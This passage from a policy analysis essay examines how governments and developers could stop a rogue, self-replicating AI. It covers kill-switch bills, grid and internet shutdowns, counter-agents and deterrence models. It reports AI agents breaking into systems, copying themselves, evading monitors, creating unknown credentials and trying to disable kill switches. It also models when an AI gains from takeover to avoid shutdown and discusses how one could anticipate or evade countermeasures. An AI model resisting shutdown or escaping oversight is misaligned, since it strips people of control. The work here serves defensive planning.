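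Real spread would probably be much slower. The researchers told the models to replicate and told them which machines to attack. Each target had suitable hardware, one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. The journey from Canada to India was demonstrated only once, so it is weak evidence of how often such a sequence would succeed. In a separate experiment with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent for the first step, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. At those rates, about one in a thousand attempts would complete all three steps, although a persistent AI could try again.

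Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he also thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Each transfer would take more than two hours at 100 megabits per second. In some of Palisade's runs, the AI instead downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public model-hosting site, although nobody had suggested this. The download would be just as large, but it might look more like ordinary use.

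Smaller models could spread to more kinds of device. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports on Anthropic's experiments with poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Small models could perform the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it after the researchers removed some of the security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

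Nobody has measured how quickly an AI's copies would double in number outside a laboratory. For a large model, hours or days seem much more likely than seconds. People might therefore have time to intervene if they noticed the problem early enough.

### Detection and diagnosis in 2026

In the July 2026 break-in, diagnosis took much longer than a few hours. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Although OpenAI had been running the agents itself, it did not trace the attack to them until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI also learned only in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier.

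In the worked example, nine days would be enough for 36 doublings. The AI would run out of computers long before then.

According to Axios, OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. An AI monitor reads the reasoning agents write out as they work and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this claim about an incident it already understood, and the next one may look different. Still, even a much smaller improvement would be valuable. In the example, a 30-minute delay adds less than one copy to the original ten.

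OpenAI says it aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would eliminate the delay of waiting for a human decision, but they would not help with an attack that the monitor missed. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. A developer's monitoring is also unlikely to see what a copy does after it has moved to somebody else's machines.

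Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be substantially easier to detect and verify than less extreme ones. That seems right once the harm is widespread and visible. But an AI that quietly copied itself at first could spread widely before doing anything catastrophic, so people might detect the incident too late.

### Deciding without knowing the attacker

Officials may know about an attack and still not know whom or what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, current and former American officials and policy analysts played the senior national security committee that advises the president.

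In the first of the session's two parts, a cyberattack struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world but did not identify the attacker. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

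In all four runs, participants discussed who was most likely responsible, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would require a forceful response and steps to prevent China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. For a terrorist attack, they might want China in an international coalition. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could prepare for a confrontation with China and work closely with it at the same time.

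Participants said that if they could not rule out further attacks, they would favour more aggressive action and be more willing to accept disruption. They questioned whether the United States could shut down the affected kinds of system on a wide scale, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Once they knew they were facing an AI, they wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

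Participants identified some actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could begin these before they knew who was responsible. HEMP, by contrast, would depend on a correct diagnosis. If the attacker turned out to be a human group or another state, officials would have used nuclear weapons against a rogue AI that did not exist.

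The exercise shows that uncertainty about the attacker can change decisions, but not how long it would delay them. The researchers wrote the week between the two parts into the scenario and did not measure how long participants took to agree. Real investigators might need more or less time. In the worked example, a week is 28 doublings, so having several options that do not depend on the attacker's identity could save more time than any improvement in execution.

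### Execution and taking effect

Some measures would take effect slowly even after officials had decided to use them. Vermeer says that if a government disabled the servers at the top of the internet's directory of names, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, because other machines store recent answers and use them until they expire. In the example, 10 copies could become 160 in a day.

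Physically disconnecting networks would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Their work would disrupt traffic gradually, so the AI could keep spreading through the parts of the network they had not yet reached. Interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks could work faster if a government controlled enough large providers. However, Vermeer expects monitoring systems would detect the disruption and probably trigger automatic repairs.

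A single HEMP detonation would affect electronics almost immediately, but a campaign of many detonations could take much longer. Nobody knows how long the gaps between them would have to be. If Vermeer's notional 150 detonations all had to be ten minutes apart, the last would come about 25 hours after the first. If they had to be an hour apart, the campaign would take more than six days. Detonations in distant places might not interfere with each other, which would shorten the campaign.

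Counter-agents would have to catch up with an AI that had started spreading earlier. If the AI started with 10 copies, people released 10 counter-agents a day later, and both doubled every six hours, the AI's copies would always outnumber the counter-agents 16 to 1. The counter-agents would need to spread faster or start in much larger numbers, perhaps from data centres that the authorities still controlled.

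### Automatic circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes two ways to organise the decision. With a circuit-breaker, designers choose a threshold in advance, and the system disconnects something automatically when conditions cross it. Stock exchanges already halt trading when the market falls rapidly, and nuclear reactors shut down quickly if they exceed safety limits. With escalation, officials start with limited measures and move to harsher ones if necessary, and each step needs approval at a higher level than the last.

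He recommends circuit-breakers mainly for accidental loss of control, and escalation against an adversarial AI.

Circuit-breakers save time but will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. Suppose a circuit-breaker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering wrongly on any day, and real incidents happen once a century. It would produce a false alarm about every 27 years, so nearly four out of five shutdowns would be mistakes. This might be tolerable if each mistake briefly disconnected one data centre. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because the consequences of a false alarm are so severe.

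He also says that a circuit-breaker should disconnect by default if something compromises its mechanism. This is a sensible precaution against tampering, but it could cause more false alarms, since an ordinary fault might also trigger a disconnection.

Escalation should produce fewer false alarms because people can check the evidence before acting. But a mistaken measure could last longer, because people have to verify that the threat is gone before lifting it. If there was never a threat, they might struggle to prove that. The RAND exercise suggests that people who fear another attack may accept drastic action on weaker evidence.

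For the most severe measures, Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real and approval at the highest political level. He acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly. He suggests that protocols may be needed for going ahead without orders if nobody can reach the people in charge. Circuit-breakers with extreme thresholds might also be useful if the AI had already damaged people's ability to respond. Both proposals would save time by removing some protection against false alarms.

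Reserving the slower process for adversarial AI is in tension with Gruetzemacher's own description of a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable AI has become independent but has not yet spread widely or built redundant infrastructure. In the worked example, this window is roughly the first day. Deliberate escalation could easily take longer, and officials would then be choosing among much more destructive measures.

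One way to reduce the tension would be to automate only the smallest measures, such as pausing an agent or isolating a single facility, for both accidental and adversarial incidents. People would still have to authorise anything wider. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a partial version of this, since pausing is the default, but it can work only while the AI is still running on machines its developer can stop.

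## What has to be in place beforehand

OpenAI can impose a 30-minute rule on its own agents because it controls the machines, employs the staff and needs nobody's permission to stop a program. A government facing an AI on other people's machines would have none of these advantages unless it had arranged them in advance. This pre-positioning has five parts:

- Devices are the equipment and software that carry out the measure, including any that responders need to keep working afterwards.
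- Legal authority is the power to order the measure and to compel people who refuse.
- Agreements commit companies and other states to act when somebody asks them to.
- Knowledge of where the AI runs includes which buildings, which machines and whose accounts.
- Trained people and tests show whether the rest works. Participants in RAND's exercise did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, which is the kind of gap that a rehearsal can find.

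A measure needs all of its preparations in place. For example, a working switch is of little use unless someone can lawfully order its use and knows which building to send the order to. The proposed measures need quite different preparations.

| Measure | Devices | Authority and agreements | Knowledge of where the AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the developer or operator | Controls that the AI cannot reach | Power to compel a company that refuses | Every facility running the model |
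| Cutting grid power | A way to isolate one site and stop its generators | Power to order disconnection and enter the site | The building and its power supply |
| Internet shutdown | Other means of communication for responders | Cooperation from network operators in many countries | Very little, if the shutdown is worldwide |
| HEMP | Weapons, launchers and protected equipment for responders | Understandings with other nuclear powers | The region, unless the aim is to cover the world |
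| Counter-agents | Tested software and reserved computing power | Permission to enter other people's computers | Little at first, since the agents do the searching |

The bluntest measures need the least knowledge because they affect everything in reach, but they are also the hardest to test. A data-centre operator can practise shutting down one hall, but nobody can rehearse a worldwide internet shutdown or a HEMP attack. The weapons for a HEMP attack already exist, but preparation also requires understandings with other nuclear powers, and those are not in place.

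### The six-rung ladder

The ranking by Colgan and colleagues takes the form of a ladder, with the most precise response at the top.

1. Detection and monitoring is up to the developer and the company deploying the model. It fails if the AI hides what it is doing or nobody is watching carefully enough.
2. Voluntary network disconnection, which includes cancelling the AI's credentials, is up to the developer and the cloud provider. It fails if the AI has accounts that no human knows about.
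3. Model-level shutdown is up to the developer. It fails if copies are already running on machines that the developer does not control.
4. Facility-level shutdown is up to the data-centre operator, who may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order an unwilling operator to act, but this would take time.
5. Compelled network disconnection involves the companies that carry the facility's traffic. Officials would have to reach many private parties, and a single missed connection could be enough for the AI. The legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.
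6. Grid disconnection is up to a utility, a grid operator or the government. It fails if backup power keeps the facility running or the AI can use computers outside American jurisdiction.

There are early signs of trouble at the top of the ladder. Colgan and colleagues say that agents in testing may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have already obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

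Their example of a mid-sized firm's cyber agent shows how ordinary business arrangements can cause failures lower down. The licence lets the original developer restrict what the firm builds and sells, but gives it no operational control over the customised agent or the machines running it, so the developer can't shut the agent down. The agent also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. Better contracts could fix part of this before any crisis, for example by requiring the firm to keep a means of shutdown that the developer can also use.

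Officials would consider cutting the power only if milder responses had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons those responses might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. An adversarial AI would try to cause all four at once, so planners shouldn't treat the combination as a rare coincidence by assuming that the four are independent. If each had a 10 percent chance of happening, that assumption would imply that all four occur together in only one emergency in 10,000.

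### Why cutting the power would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in such an emergency. The people who wrote the rules did not anticipate that a program running in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled.

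Clear legal powers would help even if officials were prepared to ignore the law in an obvious catastrophe. A utility that received an order of doubtful legality might well ask its lawyers before obeying, and almost certainly would in a less obvious emergency.

Even with legal authority to cut a data centre's grid power, officials would still have to deal with its backup power. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running in a blackout, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. This undermines the main reason for using the grid, which is to shut down the machines from outside when the operator cannot or will not do it. The operator also controls the generators, so somebody would have to enter the site and stop them, or wait for the fuel to run out.

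Suppose a site has fuel for 48 hours and the AI still has an internet connection. If the AI's copies double every six hours, as in the earlier example, 10 copies could become 2,560 before the machines stop. Cutting the site's network connections first would prevent this, so grid disconnection is worth much less if network disconnection has failed.

Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger the grid. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect at the same time in July 2024. The grid suddenly had a surplus of 1,500 megawatts, and its operators had to make emergency adjustments to keep the disturbance from spreading. A government that wanted to cut off a whole cluster would need to plan the disconnection with the grid operators beforehand.

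All of this assumes that officials know which building to disconnect. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. Governments could require data centres applying for a large grid connection to disclose what kind of computing they do. That would help identify the biggest sites, but it wouldn't reveal an AI renting a few machines under somebody else's account.

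Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best, which seems fair, particularly since they chose a case that favours it.

### Whose cooperation an internet shutdown needs

Cutting off one building may involve several network companies. To disrupt the systems that direct traffic around the whole internet, a government would need the cooperation of most major backbone providers, the companies that carry traffic over long distances between other networks. Many of these are outside the United States, so an American order would not bind them.

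The US government might not be able to shut down the internet's directory of names on its own, even though nine of the 12 organisations that run the servers at the top of it are American and some of those are part of the federal government. The servers all provide the same information, and a computer needs an answer from only one of them, so the directory could keep working if the three foreign organisations refused to switch theirs off.

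These organisations exist to keep the internet running, so a sudden request to shut it down would look like a hoax or an attack. An adversarial AI or a hostile state might send such a request. A useful agreement would have to specify who may ask for a shutdown, what evidence they must provide, and how the operators can check that the message is real. It would also have to specify how to send the restart message, since the normal channels might no longer work.

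### Legislation in the United States

American lawmakers have focused on ensuring that developers can stop their own models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the most detailed federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

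Under the bill, a company would disable or throttle several technical processes, according to the German broadcaster DW. Despite its name, the bill does not call for a physical switch. Incidents that could lead to an order include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

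The bill has large gaps. It applies only if the computing used to train the system cost more than $100 million and an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The mid-sized firm in the example from Colgan and colleagues would probably earn far too little for the bill to apply. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. That breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so it is doubtful that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it.

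Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to DHS. In that time, a spreading AI that doubled every six hours would double 60 times. DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident some other way, but it shouldn't rely on the required report to stop such an AI.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends, because otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next one. His position has become stronger because House Democrats have chosen him for their fourth-highest post and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), their party won majorities in both chambers in November.

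Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced models to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it, so it would do nothing about an unwilling developer. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill quickly on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better first and asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This is a good objection to a vaguely worded requirement, but a much weaker one to a bill with high cost and revenue thresholds, such as Lieu's.

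California has gone furthest towards letting a government order an immediate shutdown, though it does not yet have that power. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully. His executive order of September 2026 did not require a shutdown switch either. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

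UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes recommendations that would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed.

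Holding the court review after the shutdown would remove one of the delays that Colgan and colleagues identified. Two other recommendations, reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would help. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

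None of this is binding yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

Before California published its recommendations, Colgan and colleagues complained that policy proposals covered who should decide to stop a system but neglected how anyone would carry out the decision. Requiring a demonstration partly answers this complaint, but a developer can demonstrate only that it can stop the copies it controls. Stopping copies on other people's machines would still require someone with the power to compel data-centre operators and network companies to help, and California could not compel those in other countries.

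### Whether a kill switch would itself be a target

A switch that can stop an important AI service would attract criminals and hostile states. If hospitals and banks depended on the service, stopping it could do a lot of damage, and an attacker might need only a stolen password. A rogue AI would instead try to prevent people from using the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says people have already caught AI models trying to disable such switches.

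The danger of a kill switch depends heavily on its design. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the AI Kill Switch Act, describes a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, but a manual control inside the building, with no network connection, would still work. A hacker in another country also could not operate it. Somebody has to be there to use it, though, and each control works for only one site, which also limits the damage if an attacker does get in.

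Another protection is shared authorisation, in which several people hold keys and the switch works only if enough of them agree. Suppose each keyholder has a 1 percent chance of being under an attacker's control and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Chance that an attacker can use the switch | Chance that too few keyholders are reachable |
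|---|---|---|
| One keyholder, acting alone | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Any two of three | 0.03 percent | 2.8 percent |
| All three | 0.0001 percent | 27 percent |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree is better than relying on one person, because it reduces both the risk of misuse and the risk that the switch fails in an emergency. Requiring all three gives excellent protection against misuse, but the switch would fail in more than a quarter of emergencies. The weak point is again the assumption that keyholders fail independently. Keyholders who use the same phone network may become unreachable at the same time, and an AI that deceives one of them with false monitoring data will probably deceive the others too.

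Some designs are harder to protect, such as the hardware version Nitzberg described, in which chips need a regular signal to keep working. An attacker could shut the chips down by blocking the signal, and an AI that stole the means of producing the signal could keep itself running. Designers could reduce the first risk by letting chips run for several days without a signal, but a real shutdown would then take several days too.

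Vermeer identifies the same problem with counter-agents. People would want a kill switch for a hunter/killer AI in case it also got out of control, but the rogue AI could use that switch to disable its pursuer. The usual protections for a kill switch would work poorly here. Nobody can install a manual control on the thousands of machines that the counter-agents have entered, and a command from the keyholders would have to travel over networks that the rogue AI might control. People could instead give each counter-agent a fixed lifetime, so that it stopped without a command. The rogue AI would then have no stop command to forge, but people could not end the operation early if it went wrong.

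The objection is therefore strong against a single remote switch for everything, and even stronger if the switch does permanent damage. It is fairly weak against separate controls that pause one facility or one developer's model, because an attacker would gain less from them and people could soon undo the harm.

### Acting alone or by agreement

Vermeer's rule that the United States must be able to act alone and at short notice is a reasonable test of what a president could do tomorrow, because governments that had agreed on nothing in advance would probably still be negotiating while the AI spread.

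However, none of the three options he considers is fully unilateral. The United States could start each one alone, but its success would depend partly on other countries. A nuclear launch would depend on other nuclear powers not retaliating. An internet shutdown would need foreign network operators to cooperate. Counter-agents would have to enter computers all over the world, and other governments might treat them as a cyberattack and remove them.

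Many countries can carry out a measure together quickly if they have negotiated it beforehand, as the police forces that took over Emotet's servers had. The three countermeasures Vermeer studied performed poorly, and the most useful conclusion to draw from this is probably his point that prior coordination could open up other options.

Agreement between countries would most clearly help with shutting down data centres or cutting their power, because an AI could escape these measures if only one country took part. Suppose that a large model could run well in only ten countries, and that each had a 95 percent chance of carrying out an agreed shutdown in time. The chance that all ten would do so is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That is far from reliable, but if the United States acted alone, the AI could keep running in the other nine.

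Such an agreement would be difficult to reach. Governments might suspect a rival of inventing an emergency to halt their AI industries, and the rival might not want to reveal how it had detected the threat. The AI might also learn of the agreement and prepare for it. States would therefore still want some measures they could use alone. But agreeing to shut down identified data centres on agreed evidence would be a much smaller commitment than agreeing to disconnect the internet, and it would cover most of the places where a very large model could run at full speed.

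## Whether the AI can foresee the measure and prepare

Governments that negotiate a shutdown agreement with one another can hardly hide it from an AI that reads the news. How much this matters depends on what the AI could do with the knowledge. One way to measure foreseeability is to compare the measure's effectiveness (e), meaning the probability that it prevents the catastrophe if the threat is real, in two cases:

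gap = e(unprepared AI) − e(prepared AI).

Suppose cutting the network would work 80 percent of the time against an AI that had not prepared for it, and 20 percent against one that had. If officials think there is an even chance that the AI has prepared, they should expect the measure to work half the time.

Planners need to know both probabilities, not just the gap between them, because a measure that works 5 percent of the time in both cases has no gap but is still a bad measure.

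### Knowing about a measure and being able to prevent it

An AI could easily learn that most of these measures exist, because RAND has published Vermeer's paper and models are trained on enormous amounts of public text.

An AI would find it harder to learn when a measure is coming than to foresee that it might be used. The timing matters most if preparations take many resources, are easy to notice or don't last, because an AI that could prepare months ahead with little effort would not need to know the date. The AI is also more likely to find out about a measure that involves many people. An internet shutdown would require messages to network companies in many countries, whereas one person could use a manual switch without telling anyone.

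An AI that knows both of these things may still be unable to act on them. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the AI knows about a network cut and, if it knows, a 50 percent chance that it can prepare. The measure then works about 52 percent of the time. Lowering the chance of knowing to 80 percent through secrecy raises the success rate only to 56 percent, while lowering the chance of being able to prepare to 20 percent through better engineering raises it to 69 percent. When a measure is already public, making preparation difficult usually helps more than secrecy.

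### Substitutes for the internet

Vermeer lists three assumptions behind disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic, and three behind disabling the directory of names. Both lists include the assumption that the AI cannot find a substitute for what people have taken away, and both times he singles it out as possibly unrealistic.

Most of the other assumptions are about what the United States could make network operators do. Officials could investigate those before a crisis, but they could not easily test whether a future AI would find a substitute. If a current model failed to find one in an experiment, that would be weak evidence that a more capable model would also fail.

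The value of surprise depends on how long the AI would need to arrange a substitute for what it loses. If it needed weeks, an unexpected shutdown could work much better than an expected one. If it could improvise one in minutes, surprise would hardly help. Vermeer's worry about a "very clever and capable" AI sounds more like the second case. Preparation would then make less difference to an internet shutdown than it first appears, but only because the shutdown would work badly even against an unprepared AI.

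### Secrecy and physical limits

Cryptographers assume that their opponents will discover how a system works. They therefore follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a design that depended on secrecy could take years.

For countermeasures, this means relying on things that an AI cannot change, however clever it is. Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), another RAND paper, looked for fundamental limits on advanced AI. Gruetzemacher concludes from it that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if their safeguards depend on physical and mathematical constraints it cannot get around.

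Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, apply this idea to security engineering. They look for limits in three areas: how hard some problems are to compute, what information a message can reveal, and what anyone can do in the physical world. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment, use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally turn to a one-time pad.

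A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length, which Alice and Bob use once and then discard. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would produce the text that AIvan intercepts, and all keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns nothing about the content, even with unlimited computing power.

Most encryption offers a weaker guarantee, since it relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A blog post by the investment firm Pebblebed points out that computer science has a precise concept of a hard problem, but no concept of intelligence precise enough to prove theorems about. A proof that a problem is hard would apply to every possible solver, including a superintelligent one, but nobody has proved that the problems behind most of the encryption in use are hard.

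Gruetzemacher suggests how similar limits could support a shutdown. Large power stations could keep a rapid manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting them could require two people to be physically present. Robots could need regular cryptographic authorisation, enforced by their hardware, to keep working. He acknowledges that experts would have to develop these examples in much more detail. But an AI could read a full description of a well-built manual shutdown and still be unable to stop people from using it, so foreseeing the measure would help the AI little.

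*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the RAND work for relying on safeguards that have already failed. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, reached computers that were not connected to the internet. Encryption and shielded rooms do not help if somebody persuades the people inside to cooperate. The post recalls an experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a superintelligent AI and often talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him.

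Vermeer and Heitzenrater agree that an AI might try persuasion, but they argue that this might fail and could expose the AI, especially if it has to convince several people. The post considers this the stronger part of their case. Its more serious objections are that hardening could take years and that the world has far too much vulnerable equipment to protect.

These objections are weaker for a few switches than for the whole economy. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make the AI work harder, slow it down and make it easier to detect, but they do not promise perfect security. Those measures might not protect every water plant and weapons store indefinitely, but a shutdown switch only has to keep working until somebody uses it.

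### Keeping the AI guessing

If preparation takes a lot of resources, officials can gain something by being unpredictable. Suppose a government can cut either the network or the power, and the AI has enough resources to prepare for only one. The table gives the probability that the measure works.

| | AI prepares for a network cut | AI prepares for a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Government cuts the network | 0.2 | 0.8 |
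| Government cuts the power | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the government always cuts the network, the AI will prepare for that and the measure will work 20 percent of the time. If it always cuts the power, it will succeed only 10 percent of the time. But suppose it cuts the network with probability x and the power otherwise. Its chance of success is

0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 − 0.4x

if the AI has prepared for a network cut, and

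0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.7x

if it has prepared for a power cut. The two are equal when x = 0.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.45. The government then succeeds about 42 percent of the time whichever preparation the AI chooses, which is more than twice as good as the best fixed choice.

The government could publish these odds without losing anything, as long as it kept the result of the random draw secret. If the AI always discovered the result in time to prepare, the random strategy would succeed only about 15 percent of the time, which is worse than always cutting the network. The random strategy is still better unless the chance of such a leak exceeds 80 percent.

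Unpredictability helps only if preparation is difficult enough that the AI has to choose which measure to prepare for. If it can prepare for both, the government's best choice is to cut the network every time and accept a 20 percent chance of success.

I doubt many leaders would let a random draw decide whether to cut off their country's electricity, so the guarantee is probably unachievable in practice.

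The two measures also do very different amounts of harm, which is not part of the game. An AI could guess that officials would try the milder one first.

A government could also use both measures. If the two failed independently, the combination would work at least 68 percent of the time against an AI that had prepared for one, and 28 percent of the time against an AI that had prepared for both. Vermeer similarly recommends layering measures because an AI may find the weakness in any single one. But society would then suffer the harm from both measures.

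### Deterrence and provocation

Foreseeing a measure might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that an adversarial AI would find a takeover harder to plan if society were resilient and people had a credible way to contain it. But an AI could reasonably conclude that no government would black out its own country, in which case the threat would not deter it. Preparing food supplies and backup power would make the threat more believable, because leaders would have less to fear from carrying it out.

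Deterrence between states has the same weakness. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticizes a proposal for countries to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, arguing that the basic threat is not credible.

However, a credible threat could also prompt an AI to hide or strike early. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives a reward r in every period it keeps running. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means that it is far-sighted. While it cooperates, people shut it down permanently with probability p in each period. Cooperation is therefore worth

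r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the AI takes over instead, it pays a one-off cost C and nobody can shut it down afterwards. This is worth

γr ÷ (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward and a takeover is worth 99, minus any losses from the takeover itself. The AI gains by taking over unless those losses exceed about 49 periods of reward. Without the risk of shutdown (p = 0), cooperation would be worth 100 periods, and the AI in this model would have no reason to attack.

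Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but deterrence relies mainly on the possibility that it fails. If a takeover can fail, failure means immediate permanent shutdown, and attacking has no other downside, then with γ still at 0.99 the AI gains by attacking only if its chance of success is high enough.

| Chance of shutdown per period if the AI cooperates | Chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile |
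|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | above 92 percent |
| 1 percent | above 51 percent |
| 5 percent | above 17 percent |

Countermeasures deter the AI by making a takeover less likely to succeed, but they provoke it if they make shutdown more likely even when it cooperates. A government that wanted to deter the AI without provoking it would need strong measures against an attack and a believable commitment not to use them otherwise.

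That commitment would be hard to give to an AI that expects its developer to replace it. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system might take significant risks. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that escapes because it considers designing its own successor too dangerous, since the successor might not share its goals. In the model above, even a 2 percent chance of a successful takeover is worth taking if shutdown is certain after one more period. An AI that is already rogue is in much the same position, because the authorities intend to remove it whatever it does next. Deterrence is therefore more promising before an AI escapes than afterwards.

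*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how people's fears and an AI's could reinforce each other. People who suspect that an AI wants control may shut it down first, and an AI that anticipates this has a reason to avoid shutdown. The paper also proposes a slower alternative, in which the AI moves industry into space so that it depends less on people. This is far beyond any current system, but a patient AI might prefer waiting to fighting or submitting.

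The prospect of a countermeasure can deter or provoke an AI only if the AI cares about what happens after its present task and regards shutdown as a loss. Deterrence also requires that the AI expect to keep something valuable by cooperating, whereas provocation requires that it expect to lose it anyway. An agent that breaks into a company to finish an assigned task may not be making either calculation.

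It also matters why an AI wants to keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes self-preservation as a means to other goals from self-preservation as an end in itself. An AI that only wants its work completed might accept shutdown if somebody else would finish the job, but that offer wouldn't persuade an AI that values survival for its own sake.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. While it was too weak to shut itself down, its best option would be to pursue another objective people had given it. Once it became capable enough, it would switch itself off. A threat of shutdown would not deter such an AI and might encourage it to misbehave. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* warns that if training also rewards steps towards shutdown, the AI might stay on indefinitely to keep collecting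 those rewards.

### Evidence on shutdown resistance and recognising tests

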